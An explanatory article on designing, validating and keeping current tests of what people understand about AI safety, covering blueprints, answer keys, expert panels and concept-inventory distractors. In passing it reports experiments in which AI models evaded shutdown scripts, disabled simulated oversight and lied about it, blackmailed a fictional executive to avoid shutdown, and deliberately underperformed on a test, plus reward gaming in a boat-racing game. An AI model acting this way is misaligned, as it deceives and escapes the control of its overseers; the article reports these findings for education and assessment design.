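# Testing what people understand about AI safety: how literacy tests are designed, validated and kept current

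## What a test of AI safety understanding is meant to measure

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. A test of AI safety understanding asks people questions with right and wrong answers about these risks and what reduces them. It differs from benchmarks, which measure the safety of AI models. The nearest established field is AI literacy testing. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) uses Long and Magerko's much-cited definition of AI literacy as the competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. That definition doesn't explicitly cover accidents, misuse or loss of control, so the makers of a safety test have to define their own construct, the attribute they mean to measure.

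Suppose a test writer puts this question to adults with no technical training:

*A company gives an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) a single goal: process every incoming invoice. Nobody has programmed the agent to value its own survival. Some researchers argue that a highly capable agent of this kind might still try to stop people from switching it off. What is their reasoning?*

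- (a) The agent would become conscious and fear death.
- (b) The agent cannot process invoices once it is off.
- (c) A programmer must have hidden a survival instruction in the code.
- (d) The agent would come to resent the people who control it.

The correct answer is (b). Someone who picks it can probably recognize the argument among four options, though a person guessing at random would also pick it one time in four. The answer doesn't show whether that person knows the argument's technical name, instrumental convergence, or would recognize the same logic in an agent that hoards computing power. It also doesn't show whether the person agrees with the argument. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this reasoning needs substantial extra assumptions before it supports fears of catastrophe, and a reader who finds Thorstad convincing should still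 choose (b). Nor does the answer show how the person will behave. The same person may give an agent the company's bank login without reading what the agent can do with it.

### Five things that surveys call literacy

Surveys use words such as "literacy", "awareness" and "understanding" for at least five different things. The table shows how a researcher might measure each one, with shutdown as the topic.

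| What the researcher measures | How it might look |
|---|---|
| Having heard a term | "How familiar are you with instrumental convergence?" |
| Knowing its definition | "Which of these sentences defines instrumental convergence?" |
| Reasoning with it in a new case | The invoice question, with no technical term in it |
| Using AI safely | Observers watch whether a person limits an agent's permissions and can stop it mid-task |
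| Being worried about AI | "How concerned are you that AI systems will resist shutdown?" |

Familiarity is the easiest to measure and the easiest to mistake for something else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their familiarity with instrumental convergence on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". While 63% had at most heard of it, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI. Many people evidently hold some version of the idea without being familiar with the term. Others know the term without understanding the idea, and a survey that records only familiarity with the term will miss both groups. *AISCliteracy* (2025), a survey of students, treats strong agreement with the sentence "I am aware of the potential benefits and risks of AI" as a sign of clear understanding, although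 a student could agree with it and be unable to name one risk.

Tests ask about new cases mainly because people can memorize definitions. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, built a survey around 24 short scenarios with a fictional chatbot. In each scenario, something went wrong during an ordinary use, such as looking for nut-free recipes for an allergic friend. Together, the scenarios covered 12 recurring kinds of failure. The design rests on a finding from the learning sciences that people who understand the mechanism behind an event reason better about it in unfamiliar settings. Such questions are harder to score than definitions. After eight specialists in responsible AI reviewed the scenarios, the researchers revised the expected answers for six of the 24, reclassifying two and accepting additional plausible failures for four.

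Knowing about AI is only loosely related to using it safely. *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* (2026) reports a survey of 311 university students in which AI literacy predicted safer habits of use only modestly. Interviews with 12 highly AI-literate users suggest that this is because such users check AI output selectively, depending on the stakes, their knowledge of the subject, the effort involved and whether they would have to answer for the result. The survey measured safe use with a questionnaire rather than by observation, so even this modest link may not hold for actual behavior.

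Worry differs from the other things a test might measure because it has no correct level. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, a 2026 study, uses the label "Explicit AI Risk Awareness" for ratings of concern about 12 named risks, from 1 ("Not concerned at all") to 5 ("Very concerned"). On this scale, someone who is very concerned about every risk scores higher than someone who has studied the risks and concluded that several are minor.

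### The safety concepts in plain words

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate but had learned the wrong goal. The report also notes that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a question about whether a system is "aligned" has a firm answer only if it specifies whose intentions are meant. Alignment also differs from control, because people might still control an unaligned system through sufficient safety measures, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical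 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, because those means help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of it, which Thorstad quotes, claims only that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations. It is a further step to claim that agents would actually pursue those things. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that what serves one goal may damage the rest. An argument about catastrophe must also show that agents would avoid shutdown even where continuing to run would cause the catastrophe, which would itself ruin many of the goals an agent might have. For this reason, the invoice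 question ends with "What is their reasoning?" instead of "What will the agent do?"

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this difficulty arises when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. One proposed method is debate, in which competing AI agents argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments instead of redoing the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of scalable oversight that differ slightly. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform us at most relevant skills. An AI system whose training produces ten thousand simple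 answers a day, each of which a clerk could check, fits the 2016 definition but not the 2022 one, so a test writer who uses that case in a question must decide which definition counts.

Researchers have produced deception and shutdown avoidance in experiments. Deception here means systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of a goal, whether or not the system is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

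The most detailed shutdown experiment that Thorstad discusses is by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the behavior. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the result, so a test writer can safely mark "Some models have avoided shutdown in experiments" as correct, but not "AI models want to survive". Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, graded the evidence for both strategic deception and self-preservation as "weakly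 plausible". They use the grade to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behavior is.

### Items, keys and validity

Test makers call one question with its answer options an item, like the invoice question above. The answer key lists the answers that score as correct, here (b). A distractor is a wrong option, ideally one that expresses a real misunderstanding. Option (a), for example, is meant to attract people who believe that an AI system must have feelings before it can resist shutdown. Reliability is the extent to which scores reflect stable differences between people rather than chance. If the same people took two equally hard sets of items a week apart and ranked in nearly the same order, their scores would be reliable.

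Validity is how well evidence supports an interpretation and use of scores. A high score on twenty definition items may be good evidence that someone knows the vocabulary but poor evidence that they could supervise an AI agent. The principle comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement publish jointly. The current edition dates from 2014, and the American Educational Research Association's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the committee in charge of a new one. Under the *Standards*, it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test" without specifying the interpretation and use. Anyone who uses the same scores for a second purpose needs separate evidence to support it.

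The *Standards* group the evidence into five kinds:

- Test content. Specialists compare the items with the concepts the test claims to cover. A set with ten items on chatbot errors and none on misuse covers less than "AI safety".
- Response processes. Researchers ask people how they reached their answers, to find out whether they followed the argument or just picked the option that sounded most technical.
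- Internal structure. Statisticians check whether the items behave as one scale or several. People who do well on misuse may do badly on loss of control, and a single total would hide it.
- Relations to other variables. Scores should rise after a good course, for example, or predict performance elsewhere, as Jin and colleagues found when their test of generative AI literacy predicted how well students worked with a chatbot.
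- Consequences of testing. If an agency uses a pass mark to choose who approves AI systems, someone should check whether approvals get better. A bad consequence counts against validity only when its cause lies in the measurement, for instance in long legal sentences that turn a safety item into a reading test.

These are five kinds of evidence for one judgment, not five kinds of validity. A test maker does not always need all five, but does need evidence for each claim that the test's intended use depends on.

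### Three audiences

Members of the public mostly encounter AI as users and voters, so they need to recognize common failures, know when to check an output, and follow the broad outline of debates about risks they will never inspect themselves. Li and colleagues found that their 960 US participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often did not know about those that start earlier, such as developers collecting data in problematic ways. Someone can use AI tools well and still not know about these earlier failures. Many participants also said that users and the public should help address the risks, which is hard to do without knowing about them.

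Practitioners who build or deploy AI need to act on what they know. Even those who oversee a running system have different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) identifies people trained to take over control, experts who judge single outputs and unusual cases, and specialists in technical failures. For people who work with AI agents, Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, lists skills such as granting only the permissions a task requires, noticing when new evidence has overturned an approved plan, going back to a known-good state, and distinguishing an agent's claim that it has finished from independent evidence that it has. Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers the full list. Multiple-choice items could probably test the knowledge behind these skills, but a simulated task seems a better way to test the skills themselves.

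Policymakers rarely configure an agent, but they have to make decisions on incomplete evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting may allow serious harm. A legislator needs to know what an evaluation of a model can and cannot establish, and how to interpret a graded finding. A test could detect errors such as reading "weakly plausible" as "unlikely".

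A single test would also serve these groups badly for practical reasons. Items that distinguish between members of the public would probably be too easy for engineers, and much of the public would have to guess on items about agent permissions. The scores are also used differently. A survey requires only a fair estimate for a whole population, but a decision about who may approve an AI system depends on one person's score, so evidence that is good enough for the survey may be far too weak for the decision.

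Most of the measures researchers have built so far are broader than any of this. By mid-2024 a systematic review by Lintner, which Verí takes as a baseline, had found 16 scales of general AI literacy, 13 based on self-ratings and three on performance, and several more tests have appeared since. For safety, researchers rely mostly on short, unvalidated poll quizzes and on self-ratings like those Field collected. Self-ratings measure what people believe about their skill, which, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, is a different construct from the skill itself.

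## Choosing the concepts to test and agreeing on the right answers

A test plan, or blueprint, sets out how many questions will cover each concept and what kind of thinking they will require. Test makers draw it up before they write any questions, because otherwise they tend to write about whatever is easiest to ask about, which in AI safety would probably be technical terms and chatbot errors.

### Collecting candidate concepts

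The core technical concepts come from textbooks. CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety center, divides alignment failures into three kinds. In a specification failure, the designers give the system the wrong objective. In a generalization failure, the objective is right but the system learns to pursue a different one, like the agent that went to the coin's old spot. In a convergent subgoals failure, the system picks up a harmful aim on the way to its objective, such as preventing its own shutdown. Instrumental convergence would lead to this last failure, so the two terms overlap, and a test maker who collects terms from several textbooks has to merge such near-duplicates before counting the terms.

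A public test should include some textbook ideas without naming them. CeSIA uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being able to predict that a more capable system will reach its goal, but not which moves it will make. For example, an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without knowing how it will happen. A question about such a game could test whether people understand the idea even if they don't know the term.

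A chapter on misalignment leaves out misuse, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also covers malicious use and the safeguards against it. Course syllabuses show which concepts teachers think are worth teaching. Competence frameworks, which list what people should know and be able to do, show what governments and international bodies expect of ordinary citizens.

### How much safety the competence frameworks contain

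The two frameworks that matter most here contain very little on loss of control. One is a framework on AI literacy for primary and secondary schools, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. Malta's digital authority, MDIA, counted 22 competences in the May 2025 draft. The final version, published in June 2026, has 19: seven on engaging with AI and four each on creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

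None of the 19 competences covers alignment as a technical problem, loss of control or deception by AI systems, but three come close. In one, learners analyze how well a use of AI "aligns with ethical principles and human values", but the classroom examples are about targeted advertising, artists' work and climate data, not the AI system's own goals. In another, learners monitor AI as they work with it, and in one activity they watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgment should override the algorithm. In the third, learners evaluate AI systems against criteria and test cases, starting with a program that recommends music. By contrast, one competence is devoted to energy and natural resources, and another to bias.

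The framework's German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), bases its competences on 17 knowledge statements. A few relate to safety, such as that people sometimes find it difficult or impossible to explain how an algorithm reaches its results, and that AI-generated content raises the risk of misinformation and manipulation. None of the 17 mentions a system that pursues the wrong goal or resists correction.

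The other framework belongs to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. PISA will include an assessment of media and AI literacy (MAIL) in 2029, and Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* reports more than 90 participating countries and economies. The OECD published a first draft of the assessment framework, subject to revision, in February 2026. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) defines five competences: acting ethically and responsibly, accessing and using digital content, analyzing and evaluating it, participating and collaborating, and creating. The risks it discusses include phishing, malware, deepfakes, echo chambers and manipulation by algorithms. In one sample task, students decide whether an image is an advertisement or AI-generated and explain why. In another, they decide whether to accept requests such as linking two accounts,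 which is about the closest the sample tasks come to testing what an AI agent should be allowed to do. Neither the competences nor the sample tasks include alignment or loss of control.

Part of this gap has a practical explanation. Piacentini (2025), in *Shaping Future Success*, explains that MAIL leaves out deeper thinking about training data and design decisions because it is difficult to capture in a large-scale assessment. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't rule out the whole subject, since the invoice question in the previous section covers the consequences of a design decision with only four answer options. A safety test can therefore borrow from both frameworks on everyday errors, bias and manipulation, but must find its material on alignment and control elsewhere.

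### From a list to a blueprint

Once the list is free of duplicates, test makers sort it into a few groups and decide how much each group should count. In the PISA draft, the expert group recommends giving a quarter of the testing time to analyzing and evaluating, a quarter to creating, and half to the other three competences. Piacentini expects students to spend an hour on the tasks, so the first two competences would get 15 minutes each and the other three an average of ten minutes each. MAIL allocates time rather than items because it mixes short questions with long simulated tasks. If every item is a multiple-choice question worth one point, counting items is enough.

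A panel of experts can set the weights. Each member divides 100 points among the groups according to how much each one matters for the people who will take the test. The test maker averages the points for each group, multiplies each average by the number of items, divides by 100 and rounds. In the table below, everyday errors receive an average of 21 points, and 21 × 20 / 100 = 4.2, so the group gets four items. The rounded numbers will not always add up to 20, in which case somebody has to use judgment to add or remove an item.

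*Illustration only: an invented blueprint for a 20-item test of the general public*

| Concept group | Average points | Recall | Application | Evaluation | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, bias and over-reliance in everyday use | 21 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Misuse, such as scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| How alignment fails | 19 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Loss of control, including instrumental convergence and deception | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
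| Human oversight and other safeguards | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Evidence and disagreement about risk | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The three middle columns divide the items by the thinking they require. For example, items at all three levels could test specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. CeSIA describes an AI system that was rewarded for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It drove in small circles, collected power-ups, crashed into other boats and outscored every human player without completing the race as intended. A recall item could ask what specification gaming means. An application item could present a new case, such as a warehouse robot that earns a reward for every scan and spends the night scanning one box, and ask what went wrong. An evaluation item could ask whether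 a larger reward per scan or a reward only for the first scan of each box would remove the problem.

The school framework has a similar progression. For example, beginners learn why they should check AI output, intermediate learners check it against trusted sources, and advanced learners justify a decision to accept, revise or reject it. Half the items in the blueprint test application because the public mostly needs to recognize a problem in an unfamiliar form. A test for engineers would probably have more items on oversight and fewer that test recall.

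### What makes an answer right

Before anyone writes an answer key, it helps to sort the candidate items by what would make an answer correct.

| Sort of item | What makes an answer right | Example | Can it have a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The wording of a named definition | "What does alignment mean in this definition?" | Yes, if the item specifies the definition |
| Documented finding | A published result | "What did the AI system do in the boat-racing game?" | Yes, if the item specifies the system and conditions |
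| What an argument says | The text of the argument | "What does the instrumental convergence thesis say?" | Yes, even for people who reject the argument |
| Forecast or value judgment | Future events, or a person's values | "Will people lose control of AI by 2050?" | No |

Test questions about the definition of "alignment" need care because people use the word in different ways. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization, lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem". They include preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI systems good at solving problems as specified, and teaching AI agents a human utility function, meaning a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people value them. The researcher Paul Christiano's definition, which CeSIA quotes, concerns machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". Suppose an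 AI assistant tries to book the flight its user asked for, but confuses two time zones and books the wrong day. The assistant may be aligned by Christiano's definition, just incompetent. Someone who equates alignment with reliability would call the booking an alignment failure. The item writer can print the definition in the question or choose a case on which the definitions agree.

Items based on documented findings need similar care over details. "AI systems cheat at games" is too vague to mark, but "In one experiment, an AI system earned a high score without finishing the race" is correct. Items about what AI can do also need a date, because the right answers change. Piacentini wrote in December 2025 that people still did better than AI in PISA mathematics, but a test writer would be unwise to base an item on that finding.

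The difference between knowing an argument and accepting it matters most for instrumental convergence. If a question asks people to identify the thesis, anyone can check the correct answer against the literature, and both supporters and critics should choose it. A question about whether the thesis is true may have no answer that can be scored as correct. The answer depends on whether the question refers to the modest claim or the stronger ones that Thorstad disputes, which the shutdown experiments don't settle. Scoring either "true" or "false" as correct would penalize informed people who disagree.

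The orthogonality thesis is another common item topic, and a small error in wording can make a question about it unfair. In Nick Bostrom's formulation, which CeSIA reproduces, almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any degree of intelligence. A correct option would be "A highly intelligent system could have a harmful or trivial goal". It would be wrong to accept "Highly intelligent systems will probably have harmful goals", because that is a forecast that doesn't follow from the thesis.

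Test writers can often reword a question that has no correct answer so that it has one. "Should governments slow down AI development?" calls for a value judgment, so they could instead ask "Which of these reasons do supporters of a slowdown give?", which tests knowledge of the argument. A forecast with a deadline has a correct answer once the deadline passes, but by then the question mainly tests whether people follow the news.

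The school framework shows why test writers need to do this sorting before they borrow from a framework. The OECD and European Union list as knowledge the statement that AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, which anyone can verify. They also list the statement that people should understand, review and regulate AI systems, which is a widely shared value judgment. Another statement says that AI only simulates critical thinking and originality. Whether that is right depends partly on what the words mean, and philosophers disagree. A teacher can discuss all three statements with a class, but a test that scored the last two would award points for an opinion.

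### Who checks the plan and the answers

Test designers usually ask experts to check whether a blueprint covers the right concepts. The two frameworks drew on specialists in education, media and computing. The school framework credits an expert group of 12, and the PISA draft lists six expert-group members among its authors. One person is in both groups, and none of the 17 people has an AI safety organization as a listed affiliation, which may be one reason why loss of control is missing.

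More than 2,000 people also commented on the school framework's draft, and teachers made up 41% of those who answered the feedback survey. Consultation on that scale is a good way to learn whether a framework suits classrooms, but not whether a statement about deceptive AI is accurate.

A panel of 12 for the blueprint above might consist of three researchers on alignment and control, two on misuse, two on present harms such as discrimination, two on AI policy, and three sceptics who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Specialists in test design and a few members of the public could comment on the wording without voting on the content. The sceptics are included because they are most likely to notice when an answer key assumes what its author believes. They should know the arguments they reject, which general expertise in AI doesn't guarantee, as Field's survey showed. The organizers should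 ask all members whether each item states an argument fairly, not whether they accept it.

The panel can use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to prevent senior or talkative members from dominating a discussion. In the first round, members work separately and suggest concepts and corrections. In the second, they rate every item and give their reasons. The organizer then sends everyone the spread of ratings and the unsigned reasons, and the members rate again. Suppose three members reject an item because "the model lied" implies a conscious intention. The organizer could change the phrase to "the model gave a false account of its actions", and the next round would show whether the three objected to the wording or to the whole topic. Organizers should decide beforehand how many rounds to hold and how much agreement to require, or they may be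 tempted to stop when they like the result. They should also record dissent, since members sometimes move toward the majority because they are tired of arguing.

To decide which items to keep, many test makers use a ratio that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each panel member marks an item as "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio is

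(n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of members and n_e is the number who chose "essential". The ratio is −1 if nobody chose it, 0 if exactly half did and 1 if everyone did. If 9 of 12 members call an item essential, the ratio is (9 − 6) / 6 = 0.5.

Nine votes out of 12 is weaker support than it looks. If all 12 members had tossed coins to decide whether to vote "essential", nine or more would have done so about 7% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time. A test maker who applies the conventional 5% limit would therefore require ten votes, a content validity ratio of 0.67, and would revise or drop the item with nine.

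The same ratio of 0.5 can also come from very different panels. Three dissenters from different camps may simply have different tastes. But if the three are the panel's only sceptics, the ratio is −1 among the sceptics and 1 among everyone else, and the item probably has a slant that the majority can't see. It is therefore worth calculating the ratio for each camp as well as for the whole panel, even though each camp is tiny.

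Lawshe's ratio measures whether an item belongs in the test, not whether its answer key is correct. Panel members should therefore answer every question before they see the intended answers. If several of them independently choose the same "wrong" option, the most likely explanation is a faulty item. Expert review changed several of Li and colleagues' expected answers, so a test maker should allow time for this step.

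### Present harms, catastrophic risks or both

Some low ratios reflect disagreement about what AI safety is. A panel member who associates the field with discrimination, privacy and fraud may call even a well-written item on AI shutdown unnecessary, while a member who worries about human extinction may think the same of an item on biased hiring software.

People who would limit a test to present harms can argue that the evidence is firmer for harms that have already happened, and that test takers will encounter a false answer or a deepfake long before an AI system that resists shutdown. Grietzer adds that even AI that people can control technically may amplify existing injustices and threats to human agency, now and in the future, if the institutions around it are bad, so solving the control problem would leave much of the danger in place.

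The case for concentrating on catastrophic risk starts with how severe the harm could be. The victim of a biased decision can receive compensation, at least in principle, but people may have no chance to correct a permanent loss of control over AI. CeSIA argues that misalignment becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, more general and more independent of human oversight, and that a system that is highly advanced in all three respects could threaten humanity's existence. Someone who accepts this will think that a test about today's chatbots prepares people for the wrong problem.

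Grietzer favors attention to both current harms and possible catastrophes. He gives the example that teaching AI systems to understand rich social contexts, perhaps to reduce current harms, may also make them better at deception and manipulation, which a narrower view can miss. Misuse includes both kinds of harm, since a cloned voice in a phone scam is a present harm and an engineered pathogen could be a catastrophe.

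For a test called "AI safety", covering both present harms and loss of control seems better. The field's definition includes accidents, misuse and loss of control, and people can answer an item about the content of an argument without believing that catastrophe is likely. A test of present harms alone can be good, but its title should make that limit clear. Covering more topics leaves fewer items for each. In the blueprint above, everyday failures and misuse have seven items between them, so one lucky guess raises a person's result on that part by 14 percentage points. Reporting separate scores for present harms and loss of control will require a longer test.

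## Writing questions that reveal misunderstandings

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test in which each wrong option reflects a mistake that real learners make, so a wrong answer can show what someone misunderstands. Physics teachers developed the method, and most of it also applies to AI safety.

### The concept inventory method

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents the best-known example, a test of whether students understand Newton's idea of force. One question describes a truck hitting a small car. By Newton's third law, the two exert equal forces on each other, but many students think the truck exerts more because they picture the collision as a struggle that the stronger side wins. The paper lists 28 misconceptions, each with the wrong options that suggest a student holds it. Most of the misconceptions appear in several questions, since a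 single wrong answer may be a slip.

To build an inventory, test makers go through four steps:

1. They interview learners and write down the explanations in the learners' own words.
2. They sort the explanations to find wrong ideas that recur.
3. They turn each of these ideas into a distractor, in everyday language.
4. They interview people who have answered the draft, to check that they chose each option for the expected reason.

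*Evaluating Concept Learning*, teaching material from the University of Maryland's physics department, calls the resulting distractors "malicious" because they come from research on students' most common answers.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but it changed how Hestenes and colleagues interpreted their scores. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students and found that those who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students fairly often gave right answers for wrong reasons. The researchers therefore treat a score as an upper limit on a student's understanding, except perhaps when it is above 80%. They also concluded that one question had failed. Most students got it right, but believing that the stronger side wins would have led them to the same answer.

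Researchers have built concept inventories for cybersecurity and secure programming, as *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. For AI safety, the first step is to find out which wrong ideas people have.

### What people believe about how AI works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of the public data, reports the share who chose each answer when asked what an AI system does to respond to a question.

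| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses the next words from patterns it learned (scored as correct) | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% choosing the database. If everyone had guessed at random, each answer would have received about 25%, so the 28% is not much evidence of knowledge. The 45% is much stronger evidence of a misunderstanding. If guessers had spread evenly over the four answers, guessing could explain at most 6 of the database's 45 percentage points, because only 6% chose the hidden human. Real guessers avoid answers that sound silly, so guessing may explain more than 6 points, but many people clearly believe the database idea.

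The belief that a language model looks up its answers in a database also affects safety, because a person who holds it will probably blame a false answer on one bad entry and trust the other answers. Test writers have started to use this misconception in their questions. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) includes a distractor in which a language model chose "Paris" from a fixed list of facts about capitals.

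The poll's correct answer also has a weakness. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, counts "just autocomplete" as a misconception. Developers do train models to predict the next piece of text, but further training changes what the models produce, and a finished product may also search documents and use other software. A chatbot with a search function does look things up, so a well-informed person could hesitate between the first two answers. The question would be fairer if it specified a chatbot with no access to the internet or other documents. A question about "AI" in general is even vaguer. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), chatbots were the technology that most often came to mind first, but only about three in ten people named them.

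Lin finds some truth in each of the six misconceptions, and a good distractor needs some too, or almost nobody will choose it. An item on safeguards could use one of the six, the belief that safety training puts a removable filter on a neutral model. The idea is plausible because companies do add separate filters to their products, but safety training changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

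There is less evidence on how people explain an AI system that misbehaves. A natural explanation is that the system does what it is programmed to do. In the Searchlight poll, 33% said that AI systems learned to write because programmers wrote down rules, while 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text. People who believe programmers wrote the rules have to blame harmful behavior on a careless or malicious programmer, and will struggle to see how an agent could learn a goal that nobody wrote. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's description of AI systems as "grown more than they are built".

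Another candidate for a distractor is the belief that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, which even some of the AI experts in Field's survey accepted. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about social issues, found that Americans tend either to see AI as virtuous or to assume it is working toward a takeover. The first group might be drawn to an option such as "A machine is neutral, so only its users can do harm", and the second to "The system wants power over people". It would be a mistake to write distractors for only one group.

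### Misreading experiments and safety tests

CSIS warns that people easily misread experiments on misbehaving AI. In one, Anthropic researchers placed a model in a simulated company, where it read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Some readers may conclude that the model is plotting against people, and others that a staged test shows nothing about the real world. CSIS rejects both conclusions but doesn't estimate how common they are, so a test maker would have to start by interviewing people.

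Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave some of their participants an article about this experiment and then a question about what kind of experiment it was. The correct answer was an artificial simulation, and the distractors included real company deployments. The question shows whether readers noticed the staging, but not whether they know what follows from it. An item on that could offer these options:

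- (a) The model can act this way under some conditions.
- (b) The model has a lasting wish to harm people.
- (c) The model has probably blackmailed some of its users.
- (d) The model cannot act this way outside a simulation.

The correct answer is (a). Options (b) and (c) are meant to attract people who read too much into the experiment, and (d) is meant to attract people who dismiss it.

Questions about safety testing need similar treatment. Hou and colleagues also asked to what extent testing can eliminate flaws or prevent harm, on a scale from "Not at all" to "To a very large extent". These questions have no answer key, and people's answers to them change easily. The 97 participants who read three articles about severe AI risks became less confident in testing within a single session.

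A scored item needs a specific case. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 tests and observes no harmful behavior. The correct answer would be that the system showed no harmful behavior in those tests, and the distractors would be that it is safe for any use and that the tests are worthless. The first distractor is wrong because, even if the tests were a random sample of real use, zero failures in 5,000 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 5,000 at the 95% confidence level, or 600 in a million uses.

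Tests of AI models are rarely a random sample of the models' behavior. According to CSIS, a model may behave differently when it has memory, tools or signs that someone is testing it, and some behavior appears only over long interactions. In one experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model taking a chemistry test saw a note saying that its developers would not release it if it did too well. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should answer only some of the questions correctly.

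### One item, from draft to revision

The invoice question in the first section can serve as a draft. This example is an illustration, and the interview is invented.

| Option in the draft | Misunderstanding it should catch |
|---|---|
| (a) The agent would become conscious and fear death | Only something with feelings can resist shutdown |
| (b) The agent cannot process invoices once it is off | None (correct answer) |
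| (c) A programmer must have hidden a survival instruction in the code | AI does only what programmers wrote |
| (d) The agent would come to resent the people who control it | Resistance means rebellion |

In a think-aloud interview, a person says whatever comes to mind while answering a test question. The interviewer says little except "Please keep talking" until the person has chosen an answer, because asking anything earlier could give a hint. The interviewer then asks why the person chose that answer.

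Suppose the first participant is a bookkeeper, who picks (b) within seconds. "It's the only one about invoices," she says. She has also ruled out (c), because the question states that nobody programmed the agent to value its survival. When the interviewer asks why the agent would stop people from switching it off, she replies that it must have grown attached to its job. She gets the point even though she holds the belief that (a) was meant to catch.

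Her answers expose two flaws. The correct option repeats a word from the question, and the question itself eliminates one of the distractors. Looking at the draft again, the writer notices that (a) and (d) are both about feelings, so one of them can make way for a different misunderstanding. The revised item reads:

*A company gives an AI agent a single goal: process every incoming invoice. Some researchers argue that a highly capable agent of this kind might try to stop people from switching it off. What is their reasoning?*

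- (a) The agent would come to enjoy its work on the invoices.
- (b) The agent could not finish the invoices once it was off.
- (c) The agent's code would contain a rule against interrupting the invoices.
- (d) A fault would make the agent lose track of the invoices.

All four options now mention invoices and have 11 words. The bookkeeper would probably choose (a). Option (d) is for people who assume that an AI system resists only when it breaks down, whereas in the researchers' argument the agent is still pursuing its goal. The new version needs interviews too, since someone might choose (b) because they imagine that the agent feels loyal to the company. The interviewer could check for this by asking whether an agent that waters plants and belongs to nobody might do the same.

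A few interviews can be enough to find serious flaws. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) reports changes to wording and pictures after three think-aloud interviews of 55 to 107 minutes. Interviews can't show how often people choose each option, so test makers follow them with a larger trial. *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026) describes a plan to test a new inventory with think-aloud interviews and a statistical analysis of students' answers.

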